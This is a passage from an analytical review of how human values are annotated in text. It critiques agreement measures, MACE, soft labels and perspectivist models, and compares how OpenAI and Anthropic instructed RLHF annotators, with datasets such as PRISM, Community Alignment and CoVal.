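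The sentence labels are therefore a poor basis for testing the circle or for studying which values politicians combine. Counting values across a whole article would help, since two values can still appear in different sentences. Values that are usually secondary will look rarer than they are. The rule matters less if the aim is only to find which value dominates each party's manifesto.

Annotators also marked whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained. They could choose "undecided", but the guidelines favoured "attained" in ambiguous cases. This rule partly explains the finding that most values are more often attained than constrained. It can also distort comparisons between values. Suppose one value has 45 clearly attained mentions, 45 clearly constrained ones and 10 doubtful ones, and another has 35, 35 and 30. If annotators label every doubtful mention as attained,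 the first value is attained in 55% of mentions and the second in 65%, though the clear cases are evenly balanced for both. Security was the exception in ValuesML and appeared more often as constrained. That finding is more credible because the rule favoured the opposite result.

The leaders of the language groups looked for articles likely to express values, so the dataset can't show how common values are in ordinary news. This selection also makes it risky to compare languages. Annotators marked more values in Hebrew than in French, for example, but the two leaders may have judged differently which articles were likely to express values. The selection may strengthen one comparison. Values were generally more frequent in manifestos than in news, even though the team had picked news articles that seemed rich in values, so the gap would probably have been wider with ordinary news.

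### Convention or measurement

The dominant-value rule was meant to make labels more consistent. Researchers disagree about how much that kind of consistency is worth.

On the sceptical view, training may raise agreement merely by teaching annotators a convention. Harvey and colleagues point out that people can agree because they misunderstand a concept in the same way or resolve an ambiguous instruction alike. Two annotators might both label the church wedding sentence as conformity because their team settled a similar case that way in a meeting, although it supports tradition just as well.

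Harvey and colleagues also make the opposing argument, that a team must define a concept before it can measure it. In the theory of measurement they draw on, researchers define a concept, design a procedure for recording it, apply the procedure and then check the results. Annotators who each use their own idea of tradition aren't measuring the same thing, so they need a shared reading first. Scharfbillig and colleagues similarly defend their curation as a way to reconcile different interpretations within one theory.

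Schwartz's theory defines tradition and conformity, and training annotators to use those definitions brings their labels closer to the concepts. But the theory doesn't specify which value to choose when a sentence expresses both. A rule for such cases is a convention, so agreement that comes from following it isn't evidence that the label is correct. The yes/no questions used by Rair and colleagues can reveal these overlaps before the team commits to a single label, but people still have to decide whether the categories are badly defined or the texts really have two meanings.

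Statistics can separate some of the causes of a label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from this model:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors. The error $\beta_j$ comes from the item, for example because it is ambiguous, while $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of the annotator and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing lapse, perhaps from tiredness. If annotators label items repeatedly, researchers can distinguish lasting tendencies from lapses. But $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ both depend only on the item, so researchers can estimate only their sum from the labels alone. If training leads every annotator to misread a certain kind of sentence in the same way, researchers cannot use the labels alone to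 separate that error from the true label.

Chew and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which each annotator has their own true label, and a method for judging which version suits a task better. They tried the method on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. For value judgements, it could indicate whether annotators behave as if they share one true label, but they might do so only because they trained together.

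Evidence from outside the team is therefore necessary. A project could give the same written guide to two teams with different trainers and no contact, and have both label the same texts. If alpha were 0.6 within each team but only 0.35 between them, much of the agreement would come from habits that aren't in the guide. If it were also 0.6 between the teams, the agreement could be attributed to the guide. The language groups in ValuesML don't provide this test, because their leaders met every week and the groups read different texts. Even two independent teams could agree on a mistake if the guide contained it. A team can test whether a particular rule creates a result by dropping that rule for a sample. In ValuesML, annotators could relabel some sentences with every value they see, which would show whether tradition and conformity still seldom appear together.

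The most demanding test of the labels is whether they predict facts the annotators didn't know. Scharfbillig and colleagues found that liberal parties' manifestos scored highest on self-direction and achievement, ecological parties' on the protection of nature, and conservative parties' on tradition. They call this tentative support for the dataset's validity. The scores came from software trained on the labels, and a simple count of words like "environment" might also have picked out the ecological parties. Some results are also easier to explain afterwards than to predict. For example, nationalist and radical right-wing parties scored highest on both power and caring for people close to oneself, two values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

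Scharfbillig and colleagues also propose comparing the labels with surveys of people's values, such as the European Social Survey. Researchers could write down in advance how the values in a party's manifesto should relate to those of its voters, then test these predictions with labels from trained and untrained annotators. If the trained annotators agreed more with one another but their labels predicted voters' values no better, the extra agreement would probably come mostly from shared conventions.

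## Combining judgements or keeping them apart

Annotators still disagree about some items whatever guidance they receive, so the team has to decide what to store. Adjudication takes an experienced person's time for every disagreement. Combining the answers with a formula takes less work, and some teams prefer to keep the answers separate.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine judgements is majority vote, which keeps the answer that most annotators gave. When annotators can choose several values, the team counts the votes for each value separately.

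Majority vote works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator gives the correct label 80% of the time, the majority is correct 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 94.2% with five. This calculation assumes that a correct label exists and that mistakes are independent, but annotators' mistakes are often related. For example, if two of three annotators react to the word "church" in the sentence about the bakery, they outvote the one who read the whole sentence.

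Majority vote also removes every value that only a minority sees. If exactly one of three annotators sees tradition in each of 100 sentences, tradition never appears in the final labels, although a third of the answers about it were yes. The two readers of the multi-party argument had no value in common. If a third reader saw only stimulation, no value would have two votes, and the dataset would record the argument as expressing no value.

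### How MACE weighs annotators

In a simple vote, an annotator who clicks without reading counts as much as a careful one. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes a program, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), that gives careful annotators more weight. It works without known answers, using only the labels. Kiesel and colleagues used it to merge the labels in their dataset of arguments.

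The program treats every label as the product of one of two processes. With probability $\theta_j$, annotator $j$ answers from the item and gives its true label. Otherwise, the annotator ignores the item and follows a fixed habit $\xi_j$, such as saying yes half the time or always saying yes. If the true label of item $i$ is $t$, the probability that annotator $j$ gives it the label $a$ is

$$P(A_{ij}=a \mid T_i=t) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

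where $\mathbf{1}[a=t]$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. All labels are equally likely in advance, so the probability that $t$ is the true label is proportional to the product of these terms for everyone who labelled the item.

In this invented example, three annotators judge whether a sentence expresses security. Each says yes half the time when guessing.

| Annotator | $\theta$ | Label given | Probability of that label if the truth is yes | Probability of that label if the truth is no |
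|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | | | 0.018 | 0.152 |

The probability that the true label is no is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, so A overrules the other two.

The program estimates $\theta$ and $\xi$ as well as the true labels. It starts with random values, works out which labels are probably true, uses those to re-estimate each annotator's reliability and habits, and repeats the last two steps 50 times. It runs this procedure from 100 different starting points and keeps the solution that fits the labels best.

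Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which they had experts' answers. On whether one sentence follows from another, MACE was correct for 93% of items, compared with 90% for majority vote. On the order of events it was correct for 94%, compared with 93%, and on the meanings of words both methods were correct for 99%. The gains were small because most of the annotators were competent. In simulations where many annotators clicked at random or always chose the same answer, MACE needed fewer careful annotators than majority vote to recover the correct labels.

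MACE can also leave out the items whose estimated labels are least certain. Dropping the least certain 10% raised accuracy to at least 95% on the two harder tasks. In a value dataset, many of the dropped items would probably be texts that people read differently, so the remaining data would make values look easier to recognise than they are.

### A consistent minority

All three tests used tasks that were supposed to have one correct answer, and the equation makes the same assumption. It contains a single true label $T_i$ for each item, so the model treats an annotator who gives a different label as guessing. Hovy and colleagues admit that even careful annotators make mistakes, and say they assumed otherwise to keep the model simple. The assumption also means that careful annotators who read an item differently are counted as guessing.

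Suppose three annotators label 100 posts for humility. Two of them use the everyday sense of the word, say yes to 50 posts and agree about every one. The third uses Schwartz's definition instead. This annotator says yes to 20 of the 50 posts that the others chose and to 10 of the remaining 50. MACE will take the pair's answers as the truth, because that is the best explanation of their perfect agreement. With only two possible labels, $\theta$ is the rate at which someone says yes when the truth is yes, minus the rate at which they say yes when the truth is no. For the third annotator, that is

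$$\theta = \frac{20}{50} - \frac{10}{50} = 0.2$$

MACE therefore estimates that the third annotator ignores the post 80% of the time, even though this person is the only one who applied the theory. They may have read every post carefully and might give the same answers a month later. Repeat labels could reveal this consistency, but MACE doesn't use them.

Real data show a similar risk. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, meaning careless or dishonest annotators, by other means such as attention checks. In one, 123 people judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig's team scored every annotator with three measures, MACE, average kappa and CrowdTruth,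 then removed the people with the lowest scores.

For the conversations, removing the 2 to 4% of annotators who scored lowest on MACE or kappa identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody. For the survey, no method ever did better than removing nobody. As the researchers removed more people, they increasingly lost genuine annotators with unusual opinions, and the average answers moved away from those of the genuine group.

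The methods failed partly because they were designed to detect the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out were usually less random than genuine annotators, since they gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a thoughtful dissenter does.

Fleisig and colleagues tested removing annotators, whereas MACE normally keeps everyone and adjusts their weights. But the same $\theta$ determines those weights, so a dissenter who would have been among the first candidates for removal also counts for little in the merged labels. The researchers recommend using other evidence of carelessness, such as how long people took or how they answered test questions with an obvious answer. A value project could use the bakery sentence as a test question.

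### Soft labels

Perspectivism is the view that differences between annotators carry information and should stay in the data. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people see political images, follows Cabitza and colleagues in distinguishing two versions. It describes weak perspectivism as predicting one combined label, and strong perspectivism as predicting the spread of answers or the answers of each group.

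The easiest way to keep the spread is a soft label. If two of three annotators see tradition in a sentence, the team stores 0.67 instead of yes. Software can learn from these proportions directly. For item $i$ and answer $k$, let $p_{ik}$ be the proportion of annotators who chose that answer and $q_{ik}$ the probability that the model gives it. Training reduces the total

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\log q_{ik}$$

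For the sentence about tradition, this loss is lowest when the model gives a 67% probability of yes. If the team had trained the model on the majority label, the loss would be lowest at 100%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on majority labels therefore makes models overconfident about ambiguous cases.

A team doesn't have to calculate the proportions. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training a model on one randomly drawn vote per item at a time gives it the same target, on average, as training on the proportions. The training is noisier, and the extra noise grows with disagreement.

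*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested soft labels on a task close to finding the values behind arguments. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority vote tended to label these as "none". A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, against 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. The paper calls the result preliminary because the training objective changed along with the labels. If the result is confirmed, a project that trains its annotators until they agree may be removing some of the most useful information in its data.

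Soft labels need more annotators than value projects usually have. With three annotators per item, as in the dataset of Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If the population is evenly split on whether a text expresses a value, three randomly chosen people will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. A soft label of 0.67 also doesn't show whether the third annotator read the text differently or misclicked.

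Proportions also lose information about which values each reader saw together. For the multi-party argument, the two readers' answers give soft labels of 0.5 each for universalism, achievement and personal security. The numbers would be the same if one reader had seen all three values and the other none. A team that might need this information later should store each person's answers.

### Predicting a person or a group

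With each person's answers, researchers can train a model to predict how a particular annotator would label a new text. This is harder than predicting a soft label, because a model can correctly predict an even split without knowing which annotators chose which label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a competition in learning from disagreement, which therefore scored the two abilities separately. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, one team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), showed language models examples of an annotator's labels and had them predict that annotator's labels for other texts. Adding up the predictions for all annotators also gave competitive soft labels.

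Many models of this kind, including the one in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), rely on annotators' past labels rather than their age or gender. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which models individual annotators of moral foundations, cites evidence that when information about annotators improves predictions, the model has often learned personal habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. But systematic variation can include repeated mistakes. If an annotator consistently misunderstands the definition of hedonism, for example, their labels are also easy to predict.

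Individual models are also of little use for people who have not labelled anything. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, try to avoid this problem by grouping the labels instead of the people. One person's labels can belong to different groups, depending on the reason behind each. They form the groups from written reasons, from a list such as Schwartz's ten values, or from annotators' demographic characteristics, which they use as a rough substitute for values. Their model adds a set of numbers representing the group to the numbers representing the text, then predicts the label. Training also penalises the model if its predictions for a group don't match how often each label occurs in that group.

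They compared this model with one trained on majority labels and one with a separate output for each annotator, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one (0.5 is chance). On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the majority-label model scored 0.66, the separate-output model 0.70 and the group model 0.76. On ratings of generated images, the scores were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.68. With randomly assigned groups, the score on the conversations was only 0.68, so the real groups contained information.

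However, the comparison with separate outputs is unfair. The group model was given the group each test label came from, whereas the researchers averaged the other model's outputs across all annotators, which discarded the information those outputs were designed to capture. A fairer test would use the output for the person whose label the model had to predict.

The same problem is worse in their test with Schwartz's values, where AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.89. The data consist of situations, each with a stance (such as support or oppose) and a reason. A language model assigned Schwartz's values after reading the stance, which the group model then had to predict, so the values may have contained part of the answer. Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of these assignments and accepted 95%, but they were judging suggestions rather than choosing values themselves. Some of the underlying data also look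 odd. One example pairs support for putting an injured animal out of its misery with the "right to life", and opposition with the "right to not suffer", which seems backwards.

Parappan and Henao also report how much disagreement disappears when they compare only labels from the same group. For the conversations, dividing people by gender removed 2% of the disagreement, and dividing them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education removed 51%. Much of that 51% must come from the groups being so small. The five characteristics allow 120 combinations, but each conversation had only about 60 raters, so many raters would have had nobody else in their group to disagree with.

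Even if the groups are good, someone has to specify the right one each time the model makes a prediction. This is feasible if a user chooses a perspective or explains their reasons, but not if a researcher has a collection of newspaper articles and no particular reader in mind.

### Which values do 1,079 people see?

Epstein and colleagues ran the largest test of individual models on values, using social media posts. They recruited 281 Americans who used X and collected 265,442 posts from their feeds with a browser extension. They used GPT-4o to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for annotators, and to pick out posts that seemed to express each of Schwartz's 19 values, so that rare values would appear often enough to study. The final dataset has 5,211 posts.

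The 1,079 annotators practised on four invented posts and had to answer each one correctly before moving on. They then took a qualifying test of four more posts and could continue if they got at least two right. This excluded people who had understood very little, but the test covered only two values, face and independence of action.

Each annotator then labelled 30 posts, working down a tree from broad regions of Schwartz's circle to individual values, which they rated from 0 to 6. The first question was whether a post was about outcomes for oneself or for others. Annotators who chose different branches at the start could not agree on any value further down, so one disagreement could become several. This may have happened with a post in which an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator saw gratitude towards people who had helped him, and therefore the values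 of caring and dependability, while another saw a story about his success.

Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure agreement. For each post, they compared how two sets of ratings ranked the 19 values, then averaged the correlations across posts.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
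| The average of the other people's ratings | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on average ratings | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed relatively well. The personalised model adjusts the fine-tuned model's predictions to each annotator, using 25 additional ratings that every annotator gave. For one of these, annotators rated how far a post about getting the nice plates out for the holidays reflects pleasure.

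The researchers chose the 25 questions with a pilot study in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts. They subtracted the average rating for each combination of post and value, which left only the differences between people. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main patterns in those differences. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation, and the researchers took the most extreme combination of post and value from each. This procedure favours questions that divide people, but it left out several values, including humility, one of the values people disagreed about most.

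### Why the correlations are so low

A rank correlation can understate agreement when most ratings are zero. If two annotators each find one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.06, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both give caring a 6 and everything else a 0, the correlation is 1. But if one of them also gives humility a 1, it falls to 0.73, because humility moves from a tie with all the other zeros to second place. If neither finds any value, the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave out these cases of perfect agreement.

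Epstein and colleagues therefore regard 0.201 as a lower bound and advise readers to compare the figures with each other. This is sensible, but the measure can also overstate agreement because, like other correlations, it ignores differences in level. The zeros also don't fully explain the low figures, since two people who find different values in a post really disagree about what it expresses.

### How much of the improvement is personal?

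The paper emphasises that people agreed with the personalised model 66% more than with each other (0.334 against 0.201). This comparison may overstate how well the model captures perspectives, because another person's ratings contain that person's slips and habits. Averaging reduces this noise, so the ratings of a model trained on averages contain less of it too.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose everyone has the same underlying reading, and their ratings differ only through random noise. If two people's ratings have a correlation of $r$, one person's correlation with the average of $n$ others is

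$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.45 for $r = 0.201$. A model that predicted the average reading perfectly, with no information about individuals, could therefore beat both models in the table. The formula is a rough guide because it doesn't apply exactly to averaged rank correlations. For five others it gives 0.33. The researchers found a lower value, 0.260, perhaps partly because they rounded the averages to whole numbers.

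The fine-tuned model has no information about who is rating, but its ratings agree with people's ratings 46% more than people's ratings agree with each other. Its mean absolute error from the crowd's average was 0.76 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.11 for individuals. The model is therefore good at predicting the average, which is what the researchers trained it to do.

The better evidence for perspectives is the rise from 0.294 to 0.334 when the model gets a person's 25 answers. That is an improvement of 14%, much less than 66%, and some of it could come from extra data. The personalised model also learned from individual ratings of 3,000 posts, while the fine-tuning used only 600. Training a version on the same data without the 25 answers would settle this, but Epstein and colleagues don't report one. Another good test would be to give the model somebody else's answers.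 If it did just as well, the answers would not be adding anything personal.

The model was tested on new posts, but it had been trained on other ratings by the same annotators. Their 25 questionnaire answers are probably enough to tell most of them apart, so the model might have memorised each annotator's habits without learning how to use a new person's answers. Because the researchers designed the questionnaire for new users, a test on people left out of the training would be especially useful.

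The adjustments appear to be more than noise. The model changed its predictions most for humility, caring and dependability, the three values on which people disagreed most. It changed them least for personal security, but annotators rarely saw that value in the posts, which left little for the model to adjust.

For 8 of the 19 values, holding a value was linked to seeing it in posts, which is separate evidence that some differences between annotators are systematic. Republicans were also more likely than others to see several values, including humility, pleasure and the protection of nature. The link between holding and seeing a value does not necessarily mean that people project their values onto posts, because Epstein and colleagues also found many significant links between holding one value and seeing a different one. Some people may simply give higher ratings, both to their own values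 and to other people's posts. A personalised model could learn that stable difference between annotators, but it would not be a meaningful difference of perspective.

### One decision or several readings

The case for perspectivism is strongest when researchers want to know how people read a text. If half of the readers see the football player's post as gratitude and half see it as success, any single label would misreport the result. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* also warns that majority vote favours whichever group supplies the most annotators. Storing everyone's answers lets a team calculate a majority later, whereas storing only the majority label loses the individual answers.

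A single label makes more sense when annotators are supposed to apply a standard. Under Schwartz's definition, the bakery sentence doesn't express tradition, even if a third of annotators say it does. A soft label of 0.33 would record their mistake as a perspective. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* recommends single labels for factual tasks and distributions for evaluative ones, such as judging tone. Finding values in texts is partly factual and partly evaluative, because the definitions rule out some answers but don't settle whether the multi-party argument is about equality or safety.

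Sometimes a single decision is unavoidable. A platform has to remove a post or leave it up, and a researcher who can read only 500 speeches has to choose which ones. A model can predict the spread of opinion well and still lead to a bad decision, as *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also points out. Suppose 60% of people see a threat to safety in a post. One model predicts 45% and another predicts 95%. The first is closer, but if the platform removes any post in which a majority sees a threat, only the second leads to the right decision.

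People using the labels can also choose a threshold other than a majority. The researcher looking for speeches about tradition could include every speech in which at least a third of annotators found that value, since reading an irrelevant speech takes little time. Someone who wants to publish the claim that a party has abandoned tradition should require much broader agreement. Neither can set their own threshold if the dataset contains only majority labels.

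## Value judgements collected to train language models

Companies that build language models collect value labels on a large scale, usually by showing a person two responses and asking which is better. The person sees no list of values, but the labels have a more direct effect than those in datasets of arguments or news because they change how a model answers its users.

### How a choice becomes training data

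The annotator reads a prompt and picks one of the responses, and the team records which one won. It then trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to give each response a score. If responses A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%. Finally, the team trains the language model itself to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

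The last step can make the language model almost always give the answer that a small majority prefers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. The reward model learns to score the blunt answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Teams usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts from its original behaviour, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001. If a model starts by giving each answer half the time, switching to always being blunt would raise its average score by 0.2 points and incur a penalty of only 0.0007, so the preference of the 40% would have almost no influence on the result.

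The data usually don't include the annotator's reason for a choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, and another says that healing takes time. An annotator who prefers the first response has put religious comfort ahead of a secular tone, but the data contain only the choice.

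Some choices depend less on values, for instance when one response gets a sum wrong. Even then, the annotator has to weigh accuracy against other qualities. In one test by Bai and colleagues, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing, while the other is a long, confident explanation that contains mistakes. The researchers considered the admission better, but their preference model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, strongly favoured the explanation.

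### OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions in 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic instructed their annotators very differently. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. It chose them partly because they ranked responses and flagged sensitive content as its own researchers did. It gave them written definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". Being helpful included answering the question a user meant to ask, and being harmless included not giving bad real-world advice.

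For the final evaluations of the model, the contractors also had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They could rank a less truthful or more harmful response higher only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loans. When two responses were harmful in different ways, they had to rank the one more likely to hurt a user lower, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they had to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The rule didn't define "slightly", so they still needed a lot of judgement.

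But OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data. The two sets of labels therefore follow opposite rankings of the same values. Someone who pooled them would find disagreements caused by the instructions, not the people.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words helpful and harmless "as they see fit". They selected their regular workers for the quality of their conversations with the model, without checking their labels. They divided the work into two tasks. In one, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model and chose the more harmful response.

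The workers therefore needed no rule for conflicts between the two aims, but the conflict appeared later, in training. A preference model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because refusing to help plan a bank robbery is harmless but unhelpful. Training on a mixture of both solved much of this problem, so the balance between the aims depended on how the researchers mixed the data as well as on the workers' choices.

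Anthropic's guidance was partly prescriptive. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and discussed difficult cases with the regular ones on Slack. Those discussions may have produced shared conventions, as the meetings in ValuesML did.

| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 screened contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger, occasional group |
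| Guidance | Definitions, examples and rules | Mostly their own interpretation, with some examples and discussion |
| When the aims conflict | Helpfulness first in the training data; truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations | No rule for workers; a separate task for each aim |
| Agreement | 72.6% between contractors | About 63% between researchers and workers |

If chance agreement is 50%, as in a choice between two responses without ties, these percentages become about 0.45 and 0.26 after correcting for chance. The gap doesn't show that detailed instructions work better, because OpenAI compared contractors with each other, whereas Anthropic compared workers with researchers, on about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative. Screening doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's higher figure either, because a second group of contractors, who hadn't been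 screened, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between the responses. Selecting workers for high agreement could have removed some of the most useful conversations from the data.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

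Most prompts in Anthropic's dataset have a single annotator, and the public version doesn't show who made each choice. Later projects kept more of this information. DICES, a 2023 dataset, contains many people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, along with the raters' demographic characteristics. Fleisig and colleagues used part of it to show that filtering out careless annotators can also remove genuine minority opinions.

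PRISM (2024), which covers more than safety, had 1,500 participants hold conversations about values with a selection of 21 language models. They rated responses on several scales, including fluency and how well a response matched their own values. PRISM links each choice to a person, but only one person judged each prompt, so the data can show that two people like different kinds of responses but not that they would disagree about the same one.

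MultiPref has several annotators per pair, so their answers can be compared. *PLC-DPO* (2026) divides 10,461 of its pairs into those where everyone agreed, those where a minority disagreed, and those where the most common answer was a tie. When people prefer different responses, a model might do well to ask users what they want, but when most people have no preference, it hardly matters which response the model gives.

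*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators may have no preference until asked for one, and then make up an answer. It proposes checking whether people give the same answer later and when the question is reworded. Without these checks, a team may mistake made-up answers for real differences of opinion and train a model to respect them.

### Which responses people can choose from

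Annotators can only choose from the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For most prompts, the responses differed on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either secular versus traditional values or self-expression versus survival (economic and physical security). Participants chose from a response at each end of the dimension, a balanced one and a model's default response.

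People's choices varied widely in all five countries. The 21 language models varied much less, and their English responses nearly all favoured secular values and self-expression. According to Zhang and colleagues, these responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Some of the variation among people is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, including about seven on each of these two dimensions, and the researchers excluded choices of the default response. If someone chose at random between the other three responses on seven prompts, their average on a scale from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular) would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a group of such people would appear to hold varied values. The models' scores are less noisy because they average over more prompts. This difference doesn't affect the finding that models lean one way, but it does affect the 41%, which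 is the share of people whose scores overlap with those of the models.

The models' uniformity limits what a preference dataset can record. When the researchers generated four responses in the usual way, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When they asked a model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Without this variety, a religious and a secular annotator may agree only because both have to choose between secular responses, and their agreement would hide the difference the team wanted to measure.

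Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Annotators had some training but chose by their own opinion rather than a rubric. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of the choices in their own words. One praised a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Such comments help show whether a disagreement comes from a difference in values or a dislike of long answers, though people can be wrong about why they chose something.

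In *CommunityBench* (2026), three annotators set aside their own views and compare responses using a written profile of an online community. Their labels show which response fits the profile. Whether community members would choose the same response depends on how well the profile describes them.

### Preferences, rubrics and published rules

A team can ask whether a response meets written criteria, instead of which response is better. The criteria may be a rubric for one prompt or general rules for a model's behaviour. The table shows each method applied to the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, which comes from one of the datasets below.

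| Method | What the annotator decides | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preference | Which response is better | The reason |
| Rubric | Whether a response cites evidence from real trials, for example | Qualities the rubric doesn't mention |
| Published rules | Which response follows the rules more closely | Whether the annotator agrees with the rules |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its goals include usefulness and safety, but also protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Someone applying it faithfully may therefore choose a response they wouldn't want as a user.

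For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, without having to read OpenAI's Model Spec. A language model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

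The 80% is only indirect evidence that people support the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the document is open to interpretation and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The model might therefore agree with people for reasons largely unrelated to the document. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes and adopted some of them after an internal review. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

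In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to find out why people preferred certain responses. After ranking the responses, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks for no moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another asks for relevant Islamic context. A ranking alone would show that people disagreed about a response, but not that religion was the reason.

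To score a response, the researchers add up the criteria it meets, weighting each by

$$w_i = \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average has a weight of 12. One that a single participant added and rated 10 has a weight of 10, nearly as much, although nobody else saw it.

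A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible. In a follow-up study with new responses, both versions predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The rubrics evidently describe the group's preferences better than they predict one person's choices, partly because averaging removes some individual noise.

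Even the shorter rubrics contain tensions. One is for a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". It requires the model to avoid expressing personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. In the published scores, a GPT-5 response meets both criteria. The response encourages kindness and leaves a blank for the family's beliefs, but never says that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate, so its credit for the second criterion looks like a mistake.

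Checking a single criterion can be difficult in less sensitive cases too. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether responses followed instructions. Two people judged 160 pairs of a response and a criterion, and settled disagreements through discussion. Their final answers matched labels from a panel of language models in 85.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.70. A rubric makes it easier to see where two judgements differ, but people still have to interpret it.

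### Labelling the values afterwards

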